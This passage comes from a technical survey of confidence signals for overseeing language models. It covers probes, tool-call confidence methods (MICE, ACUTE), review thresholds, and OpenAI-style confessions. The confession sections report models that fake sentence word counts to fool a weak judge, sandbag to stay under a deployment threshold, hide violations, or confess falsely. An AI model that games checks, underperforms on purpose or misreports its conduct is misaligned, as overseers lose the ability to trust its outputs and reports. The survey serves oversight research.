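The model's own probability for its answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on short answers. The probe beat it only on material like its training data. On long answers, the model's own probability was useless, and the probe was almost useless outside its training data, though its score fell less when a language model graded the answers.

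Probes trained on the new data worked well there, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between the two had changed. Stacey and colleagues also found that some design choices with little effect on familiar data mattered on unfamiliar data. There, probes on middle layers performed better than probes on the last layer, and averaging over all the answer's tokens worked better than using a single token. They suggest using the probe for cases close to its training data and relying more on the model's own probability as cases become less familiar. On short answers, this combination did about as well as the better of the two signals in nearly every setting.

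Both the size and the kind of change matter. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same field, especially mathematics, but not consistently to other fields. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) compared six signals when the programming language or the set of problems changed. They first located the part of the activations that controls a model's verdict on a program, by copying it from one run into another and checking whether the verdict changed. A probe on that part kept most of its lead over the model's own probability when the language changed. But this worked for only one of their two models, and no signal reliably showed which verdicts to trust on a new set of problems.

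Signals for whether the program itself was correct transferred better, largely because they tracked how difficult the problem was. They were much less reliable for choosing between several solutions to the same problem. An overseer could use such a signal to decide which problems need a human, but should be wary of using it to pick the best of five solutions.

### Readings before the answer

The forecasting probe seems to work in a similar way. Probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. All ten responses to a question share the same activations at that point, so the probe's score can reflect only the question. An overseer could therefore send a doubtful question to a human before the model generates a long response.

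Overseers can also get an early reading without a probe, by making the model answer without reasoning first. When a 32-billion-parameter version did this on the main test questions, its stated confidence correlated strongly with that after full reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

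The immediate answer also shows how the model's probability is spread over the possible answers, which the researchers measured with entropy. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of questions in the third with the lowest entropy, 39% in the middle third, and 13% in the highest third. The researchers suggest answering at once when entropy is low, reasoning first when it is in the middle, and searching for more evidence when it is high. They tested only the choice between the first two actions, which reduced the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

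The probe can also reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out. In 1,303 trials, the researchers removed one news article from the prompt and compared the results with and without it. The stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 trials, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 trials. The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong because the stated probability had also moved. An overseer who compared the two forecasts would have noticed the change without a probe.

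### Agreement with outcomes and agreement with itself

So far, stated confidence has been tested against outcomes. Researchers also test it against how much the model's own answers agree with each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls a match with outcomes "factual calibration" and a match with the model's answer agreement "faithful calibration".

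A model's stated confidence can be faithful, meaning it matches how often the model's answers agree, without matching how often they are right. The reverse is also possible. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten and states 100% confidence, its confidence is faithful but its answer is wrong. If it is right on 37% of questions and states 37% every time, its confidence matches outcomes overall but is unfaithful wherever its answers agree more or less often than that. When the researchers raised the randomness of the forecasting model's sampling, the share of responses that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50%.

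Liu and colleagues trained models to give each sentence a confidence rating that matches how consistently repeated samples support it, a property called faithfulness. The reward also covered accuracy, factual calibration and format. The training gave extra weight to responses with above-average faithfulness when the model had correctly predicted how faithful its ratings were. They trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets, using a score that reaches 1 when stated confidence matches answer agreement at every level. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the extra weight, they scored 0.77 and 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61 when they expressed confidence in words, even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness.

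These scores don't measure how often the model is right. After training, Llama was right 41% of the time, and its answer agreement had an average Brier score of 0.26 as a prediction of accuracy. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy on each dataset would have done better, scoring 0.24 or lower. So even a perfectly faithful report of Llama's agreement would have been a poor estimate of the probability that its answer was right. Qwen3-8B's agreement was more useful, with a Brier score of 0.19 at 57% accuracy.

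Training a model's stated confidence to follow agreement among its samples could even remove useful information. In Meyer and colleagues' small test on 100 trivia questions, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models, while agreement with three extra samples had 0.765 and 0.790. The models made so few errors that these figures are imprecise, but the difference is large.

The same reasoning can also look fairly faithful or hardly faithful, depending on how the model's internal confidence is estimated. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared how decisive a model's reasoning sounds with three estimates of its internal confidence. Across whole responses, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with an estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with one from repeated samples.

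Phrases such as "probably" and "I think" express degrees of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each phrase corresponds to a stable level of agreement among a model's answers. They calculated the average agreement for each phrase on one set of questions and used it to predict agreement on others. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. An overseer who has learned what GPT-5's "probably" means on one kind of question would need to measure it again before relying on it for another.

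## Combining several internal checks into one grade for tool calls

A tool call is an instruction from a language model to another program, for example to send a message, change a customer's record or delete a file. The program usually acts at once, so a wrong call can do damage before anyone reads it. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A model asked how many grand slams Serena Williams has won might look up Venus Williams and give the user a wrong number. A model asked to remove a file called "slash.txt" might issue a command to delete everything under "/", and the user would lose all their files.

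Answer agreement is often a weak signal for tool calls, because many models repeat the same call. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, resampled calls from two commercial models and got an identical call 94% to 96% of the time. Agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, found that eight small open models gave each token in a call an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to factual questions. In one example, a model wrongly added a year to a call, and every repeated sample contained the same mistake.

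Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence, such as how the model forms the call internally or a second model's estimate of how plausible the call is. These are internal checks, and a developer who uses several has to combine them into a result an overseer can act on.

### How MICE rates a call

MICE stands for model-internal confidence estimators. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's activations determine the next token. MICE also uses the earlier layers, to measure how close each of them already was to the final call. It works in five steps:

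1. The model writes the tool call, choosing the most probable token each time.
2. A program decodes a provisional version of the call from each intermediate layer.
3. A separate language model, DeBERTa, measures how similar each provisional version is to the final call.
4. The program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the final call to get the raw confidence. It leaves out formatting tokens that appear in every call, because they add noise.
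5. A classifier takes the similarities and the raw confidence and gives a probability that the call is right.

The second step uses a technique called the logit lens. To choose a token, the model multiplies the last layer's activations by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

$$y_t^{(i)} = \arg\max\left(h_{t-1}^{(i)}\,W_{\text{out}}\right)$$

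Here $h_{t-1}^{(i)}$ is the activation at layer $i$ just before position $t$, and $y_t^{(i)}$ is the token with the highest score. The third step measures similarity with BERTScore, which turns the tokens of both texts into vectors and matches the closest ones. A model with 32 layers gives 31 similarities, so the classifier has 32 inputs.

In one example, a user asked for the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days. The provisional texts from layers 5 and 15 were gibberish. Layer 25 produced a jumble that included "rain", "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 31 produced most of the call. The last layer produced a clean request to a weather service, with the city and the number of days.

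The similarities improved the estimates, but it is unclear what they measure. Subramani and colleagues expected a call that forms gradually over the later layers to be more trustworthy than one that changes sharply at the end. At some layers, correct calls had slightly higher similarities than wrong ones, but the classifier's weights showed no clear pattern across layers, so the results don't establish this.

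### Results on 50 tools

Subramani and colleagues tested three small Llama models on requests that GPT-3.5 had helped to generate, covering 50 tools. For each model, they trained a classifier on 1,500 calls and tested it on another 750. A call counted as right only if it exactly matched the reference. The better of their two classifiers was a random forest, which averaged the votes of 1,000 decision trees.

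The MICE paper compares its method with the model's raw confidence and with two ways of adjusting that confidence using past calls. One groups calls into 25 bins by confidence, and the other, kernel regression, takes a weighted average over calls with similar confidence.

To measure usefulness, they gave an agent 1 point for running a right call, nothing for holding a call back, and a penalty of $L$ for running a wrong one. If the call has a probability $p$ of being right, running it pays when

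$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With penalties of 1/9, 1 and 9, the agent should run calls with confidence above 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The table gives the average points per call for the two larger penalties. Smooth ECE averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of using bins.

| Model and signal | Smooth ECE | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 9 |
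|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Llama 3 8B, 25 bins | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MICE | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw confidence | 0.229 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 bins | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MICE | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, raw confidence | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 25 bins | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
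| Llama 3.2 3B, MICE | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

When errors carried a large penalty, an agent that trusted the raw confidence did worse than one that ran no calls. Relabelling fixed the calibration but didn't make the confidence better at separating correct calls from incorrect ones. Subramani (2026) explains in *Harnessing the Latent Space* that relabelling squeezes the confidence into a narrow range around the model's overall accuracy. No call then reaches 0.9, so the agent runs none and scores zero.

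MICE did better at both penalties, but the gains at a penalty of 9 were small, and for Llama 3.2 the gain could be due to chance. On Llama 3 8B's 750 calls, MICE earned 18 points. A perfect signal would have earned 315, because the scores imply that about 42% of the calls were right.

The classifier also performed poorly on new tools. When Subramani and colleagues trained it on 49 tools and tested it on the one they had left out, it did about as well as relabelled raw confidence. At a penalty of 9, its scores for the three models were slightly below zero, so an agent would have lost points by relying on it. A developer who adds a tool should collect marked calls for it before using the old classifier to decide which of its calls to run.

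### ACUTE and a measure that includes risk

MICE is slow because it runs DeBERTa once for every layer. If the main model were the same size as DeBERTa, each request would take 40 to 50 times as long. The ACUTE protocol (activation-based confidence, utility and trust estimation), which Subramani and colleagues published in June 2026, drops the provisional texts and gives the activations directly to the classifier. One version averages a single layer's activations over the output tokens. Another reduces each layer's activations to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. For a model that took almost 16 seconds to write a call, the trained classifier added less than a thousandth of a second.

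ACUTE also comes with a new measure, EURO (expected utility renormalized by the oracle), which addresses two objections to ECE, that a constant signal can get a perfect score and that the score does not account for the risk of the task. The points in the MICE experiments already addressed both objections, but unlike EURO, they gave no credit for stopping a wrong call.

It starts from two quantities. $U_r$ is what the overseer gains by trusting a right output instead of stopping it, and $U_w$ is what they gain by stopping a wrong output instead of trusting it. Only their relative size matters:

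$$u = \frac{U_w}{U_r + U_w}$$

The value of $u$ expresses the risk of the task, and it is also the confidence above which trusting an output pays. With the MICE penalty of 9, $U_r$ is 1, $U_w$ is 9 and $u$ is 0.9. If a system produces $R$ right outputs and $W$ wrong ones, and the overseer trusts $R_t$ of the right ones and stops $W_s$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\mathrm{EURO} = \frac{(1-u)R_t + u\,W_s}{(1-u)R + u\,W}$$

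The score ranges from 0, when every decision is wrong, to 1, when every decision is right. Subramani and colleagues average it over all values of $u$ from 0 to 1. A constant signal of 50% for a system that is right half the time then averages 0.75, so a signal can score fairly well without carrying any information about individual outputs.

ACUTE was tested on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average results for tool calls, with 1,000 calls for training and 1,000 for testing.

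| Signal | Smooth ECE | Average EURO |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Raw confidence, relabelled with bins | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| The same number for every call | 0.001 | 0.78 |
| ACUTE, 20 numbers per layer | 0.06 | 0.88 |

Relabelled raw confidence was no more useful than a constant. ACUTE was clearly more useful, despite a somewhat higher calibration error. With one model, its activation-based versions did better after 25 marked calls than the relabelled signals after 1,000. ACUTE's advantage was smaller on multiple-choice questions (0.83 against 0.79) and almost disappeared on summaries of scientific papers (0.78 against 0.77). The test calls came from the same collection as the training calls, so these results don't show how well ACUTE would work on a new tool.

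When the risk is high, EURO can give a high score to a system that does nothing. At $u = 0.9$, an agent with Llama 3 8B's accuracy that never ran a call would score 0.926, and the same agent with MICE would score 0.930. On the points scale, they would score 0 and 0.024, which makes it easier to see that the first agent is useless. An overseer who reads a EURO score should compare it with the score for never running a call.

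### Setting the boundaries of a grade

Both measures assume that the agent either runs a call or drops it. With an overseer available, there is a third option, to have a person review the call first. Suppose a right call gains 1, a wrong one costs 9, a review costs 0.2 and refusing the call gains 0. Suppose also that the overseer catches every error and lets every right call through. The expected values are:

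- run without review: $p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$
- review: $p - 0.2$
- refuse: $0$

Running the call is better than review when $10p - 9 > p - 0.2$, which means $p$ is above about 0.978. Review is better than refusal when $p$ is above 0.2. This gives three grades: "proceed" above 0.978, "check" between 0.2 and 0.978, and "stop" below 0.2. For a call with a 95% chance of being right, running gains 0.5 on average and review gains 0.75, so it belongs in "check" even though running it would also be better than refusing it.

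If a wrong call has a loss of $L$ and a review has a loss of $c$, the lower boundary is $c$ and the upper boundary is $1 - c/L$.

| Cost of a wrong call | Cost of a review | "Stop" below | "Proceed" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.978 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.950 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.998 |

Lowering the cost of a review widens the middle grade at both ends, while raising the cost of an error moves only the upper boundary. With an error cost of 9, the middle grade disappears once a review costs 0.9. The system then runs calls with confidence above 0.9 and refuses the rest.

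The lower boundary depends heavily on the assumption that review catches every error. If the overseer misses one wrong call in five, a reviewed call is worth $p - 1.8(1-p) - 0.2$, and review is better than refusal only when $p$ is above 0.71. The upper boundary falls only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.972. If the overseer catches and corrects every error, a reviewed call is worth 0.8 whatever $p$ is, so review is always better than refusal.

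Adding review can matter more than improving the signal. With Llama 3 8B, an overseer who reviewed every call would gain 0.22 per call (0.42 minus 0.2 for the review), about nine times what MICE gained without review. The overseer could then use MICE to reject, without review, calls with less than a 20% chance of being right.

The same probability of being right can lead to different grades for different tools. A call with a 95% chance of being right would be graded "proceed" for a search where an error means a loss of 1, and "check" for a refund where an error means a loss of 9. A grade whose boundaries depend on the loss from an error recommends an action, and an overseer who reads "proceed" as a fixed level of accuracy will misjudge some calls.

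The upper boundary also requires a very accurate probability. "Proceed" covers the range from 0.978 to 1, a width of only 0.022, while MICE had an average calibration error of 0.03 to 0.04. The error at the very top of the scale may differ greatly from that average, so the developer has to measure directly how often calls graded "Proceed" are correct.

### How many trials a grade needs

A developer can test "proceed" by collecting calls with that grade and having someone mark each one right or wrong. If only 97.8% of such calls were right, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ independent trials would be $0.978^n$. The developer needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

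$$0.978^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.978} \approx 135$$

If a developer runs 135 trials without an error, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 97.8% of calls are right. If one call is wrong, they need about 214 trials in total to support the same claim. An 80% boundary needs only 14 error-free trials, a 99% boundary needs 299, and a 99.8% boundary needs about 1,500. The most dangerous tools therefore need the most testing, and a system may also call them least often.

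Passing such a test requires an accuracy well above the boundary. If 99% of "proceed" calls are right, the chance of 135 trials without an error is about 26%. If 99.9% are right, the chance is about 87%.

Only calls that received the grade in question count as trials. If one call in ten receives "proceed", the developer needs about 1,350 calls to find 135 of them, nearly twice as many as the whole MICE test set. The developer should also fix the boundary before the test, because trying several boundaries on the same calls and keeping one without errors will probably overstate the accuracy. A new version of the model can change which calls receive the grade and how often they are right, so the old trials may no longer support the claim.

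Current signals may place few calls above such a boundary. Ye and colleagues tested holding back the 30% of calls with the lowest confidence. On the simplest tasks, with only one function available, accuracy on the remaining calls rose from just under 92% to 96%. On tasks that required several calls and a choice of functions, it rose from 79% to 86%. Neither group of remaining calls would qualify as a whole for "proceed" when a wrong call carries a loss of 9 and a review a loss of 0.2, though a smaller group with the highest confidence might.

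### Three ways to combine the checks

MICE and ACUTE use a trained classifier to combine their measurements. A developer could instead use the lowest reading as the grade, or apply a fixed rule in which any failed check lowers the grade. The table shows four invented calls, each with three checks that give a reading between 0 and 1. It uses a plain average in place of the classifier, and a check fails if its reading is below 0.8.

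| Call | Readings | Average | Worst reading | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Proceed |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Check |
| C | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Check |
| D | 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Check |

The average is the same for call A, where the checks raised mild doubts, and call B, where they raised a single larger one. The worst reading is the same for B, with one doubtful check, and C, with three. The fixed rule gives B, C and D the same grade, although one of D's checks failed by a wide margin.

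A trained classifier can do better than a plain average because it learns how much weight to give each check. But the overseer sees only the final probability, which may be high despite a very poor result on one check if the results on others were strong. The classifier also learns its weights from the calls in its training data, and the overseer can't tell from the probability when a new call differs from those enough that other weights would be better.

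Zhao and colleagues measured how much the best check varies with the kind of call. They gave a second, open model the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the proposed call, then computed several scores from its token probabilities. The verdict score was the probability that the second model answers "yes" when asked whether the call is right. The argument score was the probability it gave to the values passed to the tool, such as a date or an amount. When the user had left out a required value, the verdict score had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. On some other calls, the verdict score had an AUROC of 0.71 and the argument score 0.55.

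Averaging the rankings from the two checks was safer than using either check alone. Across the kinds of call, the average's AUROC was at most 0.019 below that of the best available signal, whereas the AUROC of either check alone could be 0.17 or more below it. A trained classifier generally did no better than this average. Adding a third check did not always help, and it lowered the AUROC from 0.655 to 0.625 on calls that used one function's result as another's input.

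The average worked only after Zhao and colleagues had used marked calls to find out whether a high reading on each check indicated a correct call or an error. On some kinds of call, a high probability for the arguments indicated an error, because the second model assigned a higher probability to a common or default value than to the unusual one the user had asked for. Without a correction for this, the combined signal could do worse than chance. The same problem would affect the worst reading and the fixed rule, so a developer needs some marked calls even for rules that require no training.

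Using the lowest value as the grade suits token probabilities, since they share a scale and one wrong token can ruin a call. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the lowest token probability in a call had an AUROC of 0.72 and a smooth ECE (calibration error) of 0.075. The product of the token probabilities ranked calls better, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its smooth ECE was 0.147 because it was often too low. When they counted only tokens where a different choice could make the call wrong, such as function names and argument values, smooth ECE fell to 0.053 for the lowest probability and 0.091 for the product.

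Using only the lowest reading as the grade discards the others, so an overseer can't tell whether the other checks support it or contradict it. The lowest reading also tends to fall as a developer adds checks, because each new check is another chance of an unusually low reading. Readings from different sources need converting to a common scale before they are compared, because a similarity of 0.7 between two texts and a 0.7 probability of "yes" don't imply the same chance of error.

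A fixed rule is the easiest to explain and inspect, because an overseer can read the pass marks and work out why a call received its grade. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose each of four checks wrongly fails 5% of correct calls, independently of the others. The rule then lowers the grade of $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, of correct calls. With ten checks, it would lower the grade of 40%. If each of the four checks also catches half of the wrong calls independently, only one wrong call in 16 passes them all. In practice, more would get through, because checks on the same model often miss the same errors.

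The fixed rule also treats every failure alike. Zhao and colleagues found the verdict almost uninformative on calls with a missing value, but a failed verdict lowers the grade as much on those calls as on calls where the verdict works well. The rule doesn't give a probability either, so a developer who wants to use boundaries based on costs must first measure how often calls are right when no check fails, when one fails and when several fail.

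Whichever rule sets the grade, the developer can display the individual readings next to it to help the overseer decide where to look, much as the delivery robot's dispatcher needed separate ratings for the roads and the plan. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of a call's arguments that were right had a correlation of 0.41 with their argument reading, but only 0.02 with their verdict. If a refund receives "check" because of a low argument reading, the overseer could start with the amount and the account number. A correlation of 0.41 still leaves many exceptions, so the overseer should not approve the refund just because those two values are right.

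## Asking a model to report its own rule-breaking and internal state

Checking whether a tool call is correct won't show whether the agent broke a rule in making it. The overseer could compare the agent's record with its instructions, but it is quicker to ask the model, either about what it did or about what happened inside it while it worked.

### Confessions and their separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write such reports on its conduct. After the model has answered, a program sends a message asking for a confession, which has three parts:

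- a list of the instructions, constraints and aims, stated or implied, that the answer should have met;
- a verdict on each one, with reasons;
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef who tries a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it said it had described the sport as requested but had not met the word counts.

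During training, the answer earns its usual reward. A separate reward model, the judge, scores only the confession, checking that the list is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the uncertainties are fully covered. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Developers don't need to tell the judge in advance whether the model complied, so they can add confessions to all their ordinary training tasks.

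### When admitting a failure earns more than hiding it

The judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so cheating earns more reward on the task. But afterwards the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge has to check only that one claim. Even if a denial would fool the judge half the time, an admission earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

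More generally, let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. Admitting the failure earns more than denying it when $a > d$, even if the judge isn't good at finding faults.

That is likely for a blatant trick and less likely for a subtle one. Suppose the judge would notice a trick unaided only 2% of the time, so $d$ is 0.98, and misunderstands 5% of true admissions, so $a$ is 0.95. Denial then earns more. A developer could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ whenever the judge catches a denial, which changes the condition to

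$$a > d - \lambda(1-d)$$

With these figures, $\lambda$ has to be more than 1.5 times the normal reward. If the judge never catches a denial, no penalty is large enough. A model could also confess to several small faults but leave out the serious one, and a judge that had missed it might score the list as complete.

The argument also requires the model to know what it did. Suppose the judge recognises every accurate verdict, and the model puts the chance that it broke an instruction at 30%. The verdict "complied" then has a 70% chance of being right, so it earns more on average than an admission. With two possible verdicts, the reward favours an admission only when the model puts that chance above 50%, the same low boundary as in the radiology scoring. An overseer who wants to hear about a 10% risk has to look for it in the list of uncertainties. If the model has no idea that it broke an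 instruction, its honest verdict is "complied". *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a similar limit. Training a model to admit its mistakes also made it more willing to reveal hidden objectives, but only those it could put into words.

OpenAI tested the argument on the word-count task, using a weak judge that was bad at counting to score both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model learned tricks such as the numbers in brackets, and the judge missed more of its failures. The weak judge gave the answers higher scores while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Meanwhile, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also accurate when the model had complied, so it had not simply learned to confess every time.

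This result supports the argument for a task where both of the argument's conditions hold. In the chef example, the model's reasoning included a statement that its counts might not be exact, so the model had some awareness of the problem. The judge could also easily confirm a wrong count once the confession pointed to it. The experiment doesn't test a violation that the judge would struggle to understand even after an explanation.

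### What the 4.4% figure counts

OpenAI also tested confessions on sets of tasks designed to provoke bad conduct, such as scheming, cheating on tests and inventing facts. On average across these evaluations, the model broke an instruction and then did not confess in 4.4% of all responses. Because the total includes responses in which the model did nothing wrong, an overseer can't tell from this figure what share of violations go unreported. That share depends on how often the model breaks instructions, as the table shows for four invented rates. The last column assumes that the model never confesses to something it didn't do.

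| Responses that break an instruction | Violations that go unreported | "Complied" reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 22% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 18% |

In the first row, the model hides or misses nearly all of its violations and still has the 4.4% figure. To compare two models, an overseer needs the second and third columns for each.

Barak and colleagues later analysed confessions from a somewhat improved version of the training. For each evaluation, they gave a separate judge a definition of the bad behaviour and had it sort the confessions into five categories.

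| Category | What the confession contains |
|---|---|
| Failed objective | Names an objective and states that the behaviour made the model fail it |
| Mentioned elsewhere | Reports the behaviour but doesn't link it to a failed objective |
| Unsure | Discusses the behaviour but leaves open whether it happened |
| Not mentioned | Doesn't discuss the behaviour |
| Denied | States that the behaviour did not happen |

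A confession counts as good only if it reports "failed objective" when the behaviour happened, or "not mentioned" or "denied" when it didn't. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its reports were already mostly right. When the model had behaved badly, training mainly produced more confessions that named a failed objective and fewer that were unsure. An overseer who already checks every "unsure" report would gain less from this change than one who acts only on clear admissions.

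Results on one evaluation seemed to get worse with training. It tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, and the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, fewer of the confessions about sandbagging fell into the top category. Barak and colleagues read them and found that most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it did so to stay under the threshold. Such a report would still prompt an overseer to check the answers, but without the motive, the overseer might conclude that the model lacks the skill.

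A model can also confess to things it doesn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. Llama falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. With only 40 questions per trait, these rates are imprecise, but the gap between the models is large. An overseer would have to measure how often a model falsely confesses before deciding how much weight to give its admissions.

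### Mistakes the model doesn't know about

In both posts, confessions failed mostly when the model was confused. OpenAI found that almost all unreported violations came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Barak and colleagues add that the more blatant and deliberate the misconduct, the easier it should be for the model to give convincing evidence of it.

This is reassuring about deception, but it is a serious weakness in a reliability signal. An overseer needs the signal most when the system is wrong without recognizing it, but then the misunderstanding that produced the wrong output also produces the verdict "complied". For example, an agent might misread "don't change the billing settings" as applying only to one customer, change the settings for everyone else, and honestly report that it followed the instruction. The models that Yax and colleagues studied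 had the same problem with facts, giving high confidence to answers that were consistently wrong.

Results from provoked misconduct may not carry over to ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reports 95% of its deliberate shortcuts and 30% of its honest mistakes. If an evaluation produces 80 shortcuts and 20 mistakes, the model reports 82 of the 100 violations. If ordinary use produces 10 shortcuts and 90 mistakes, it reports only about 37. Any model that reports shortcuts more reliably than mistakes will report a larger share of its violations when a test provokes mostly shortcuts than when ordinary use produces mostly mistakes.

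If a model rarely confesses falsely, its admission that it broke a rule is a good reason to check the output. A verdict of "complied" mainly indicates that the model didn't knowingly cut corners, and is much weaker evidence that the output is right.

### Asking a model whether its computation has changed

It is hard to establish what a model "knew" when it made a mistake, so it is hard to tell whether a report about its internal state is accurate. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, avoided this problem by changing the internal state himself. His program runs an ordinary test question through the model once as normal, then alters one part of the computation. In the main experiments, it altered the residual stream at layer 16, the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. The program then asks the model whether its computation changed and how confident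 it is in that answer.

For comparison, the model gets the same questions in a sham condition, with nothing altered. A model that always answered "yes, something changed" would appear to detect every alteration if there were no sham runs, but including them gives it an AUROC of 0.5, because its answer is the same in both conditions. Ferrara also included a reader that saw only the visible text, and random alterations to test whether the model could tell them from the targeted ones.

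He tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama, Gemma, GLM, Phi and DeepSeek families. None could reliably tell an altered run from a sham run. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" in every usable trial. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs.

The most precise result comes from these two models alone. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, their yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, and Ferrara's analysis rules out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points over chance. The comparison of all eight models has only 508 usable pairs, and two of the models contributed just 10 and 12 because most of their answers were unusable. Ferrara found no ability in the other six models, but did not show that any ability they have must be tiny.

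The models failed even though the information was present in their activations. A probe at the altered layer distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. Probes on later layers made no errors on the 48 test examples. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 800 examples to report this kind of alteration. It then answered correctly on all 100 new alterations and all 100 sham runs. A fairly small amount of training was therefore enough to let the model report information it already had.

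### A weak signal in the confidence

The confidence that came with the answers did carry some information in two models. Ferrara found that it separated right from wrong answers about the alteration with an AUROC of 0.647 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.587 for GLM-4-9B.

Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no change", so it was right in every sham run and wrong in every altered run. Its 0.647 therefore measures how well its confidence separates the two kinds of run, and Ferrara points out that it is "not about calibration at all". The model's average confidence was 0.62 when its computation had been altered and 0.86 when it hadn't. GLM-4-9B did sometimes report a change, but its confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of only 0.571 (the lower end of the 95% interval was 0.503). These were the two largest of eight results, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting them. He treats the Qwen result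 as established and the GLM result as suggestive.

An overseer would learn nothing from Qwen's yes-or-no answers alone, but would get a weak warning from the confidence attached to them. The lower confidence may not mean that the model detected anything, though. Ferrara distinguishes a report that represents an internal change from one that the change merely disturbs, and an alteration that disrupts the model's processing could lower its confidence without any self-monitoring.

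These experiments artificially altered fairly small models, so they leave open whether a model can recognise its own ordinary mistakes. Ferrara cites earlier work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which a large model sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into its activations and gave no false alarms in 100 runs where nothing had been inserted.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outside reader does?

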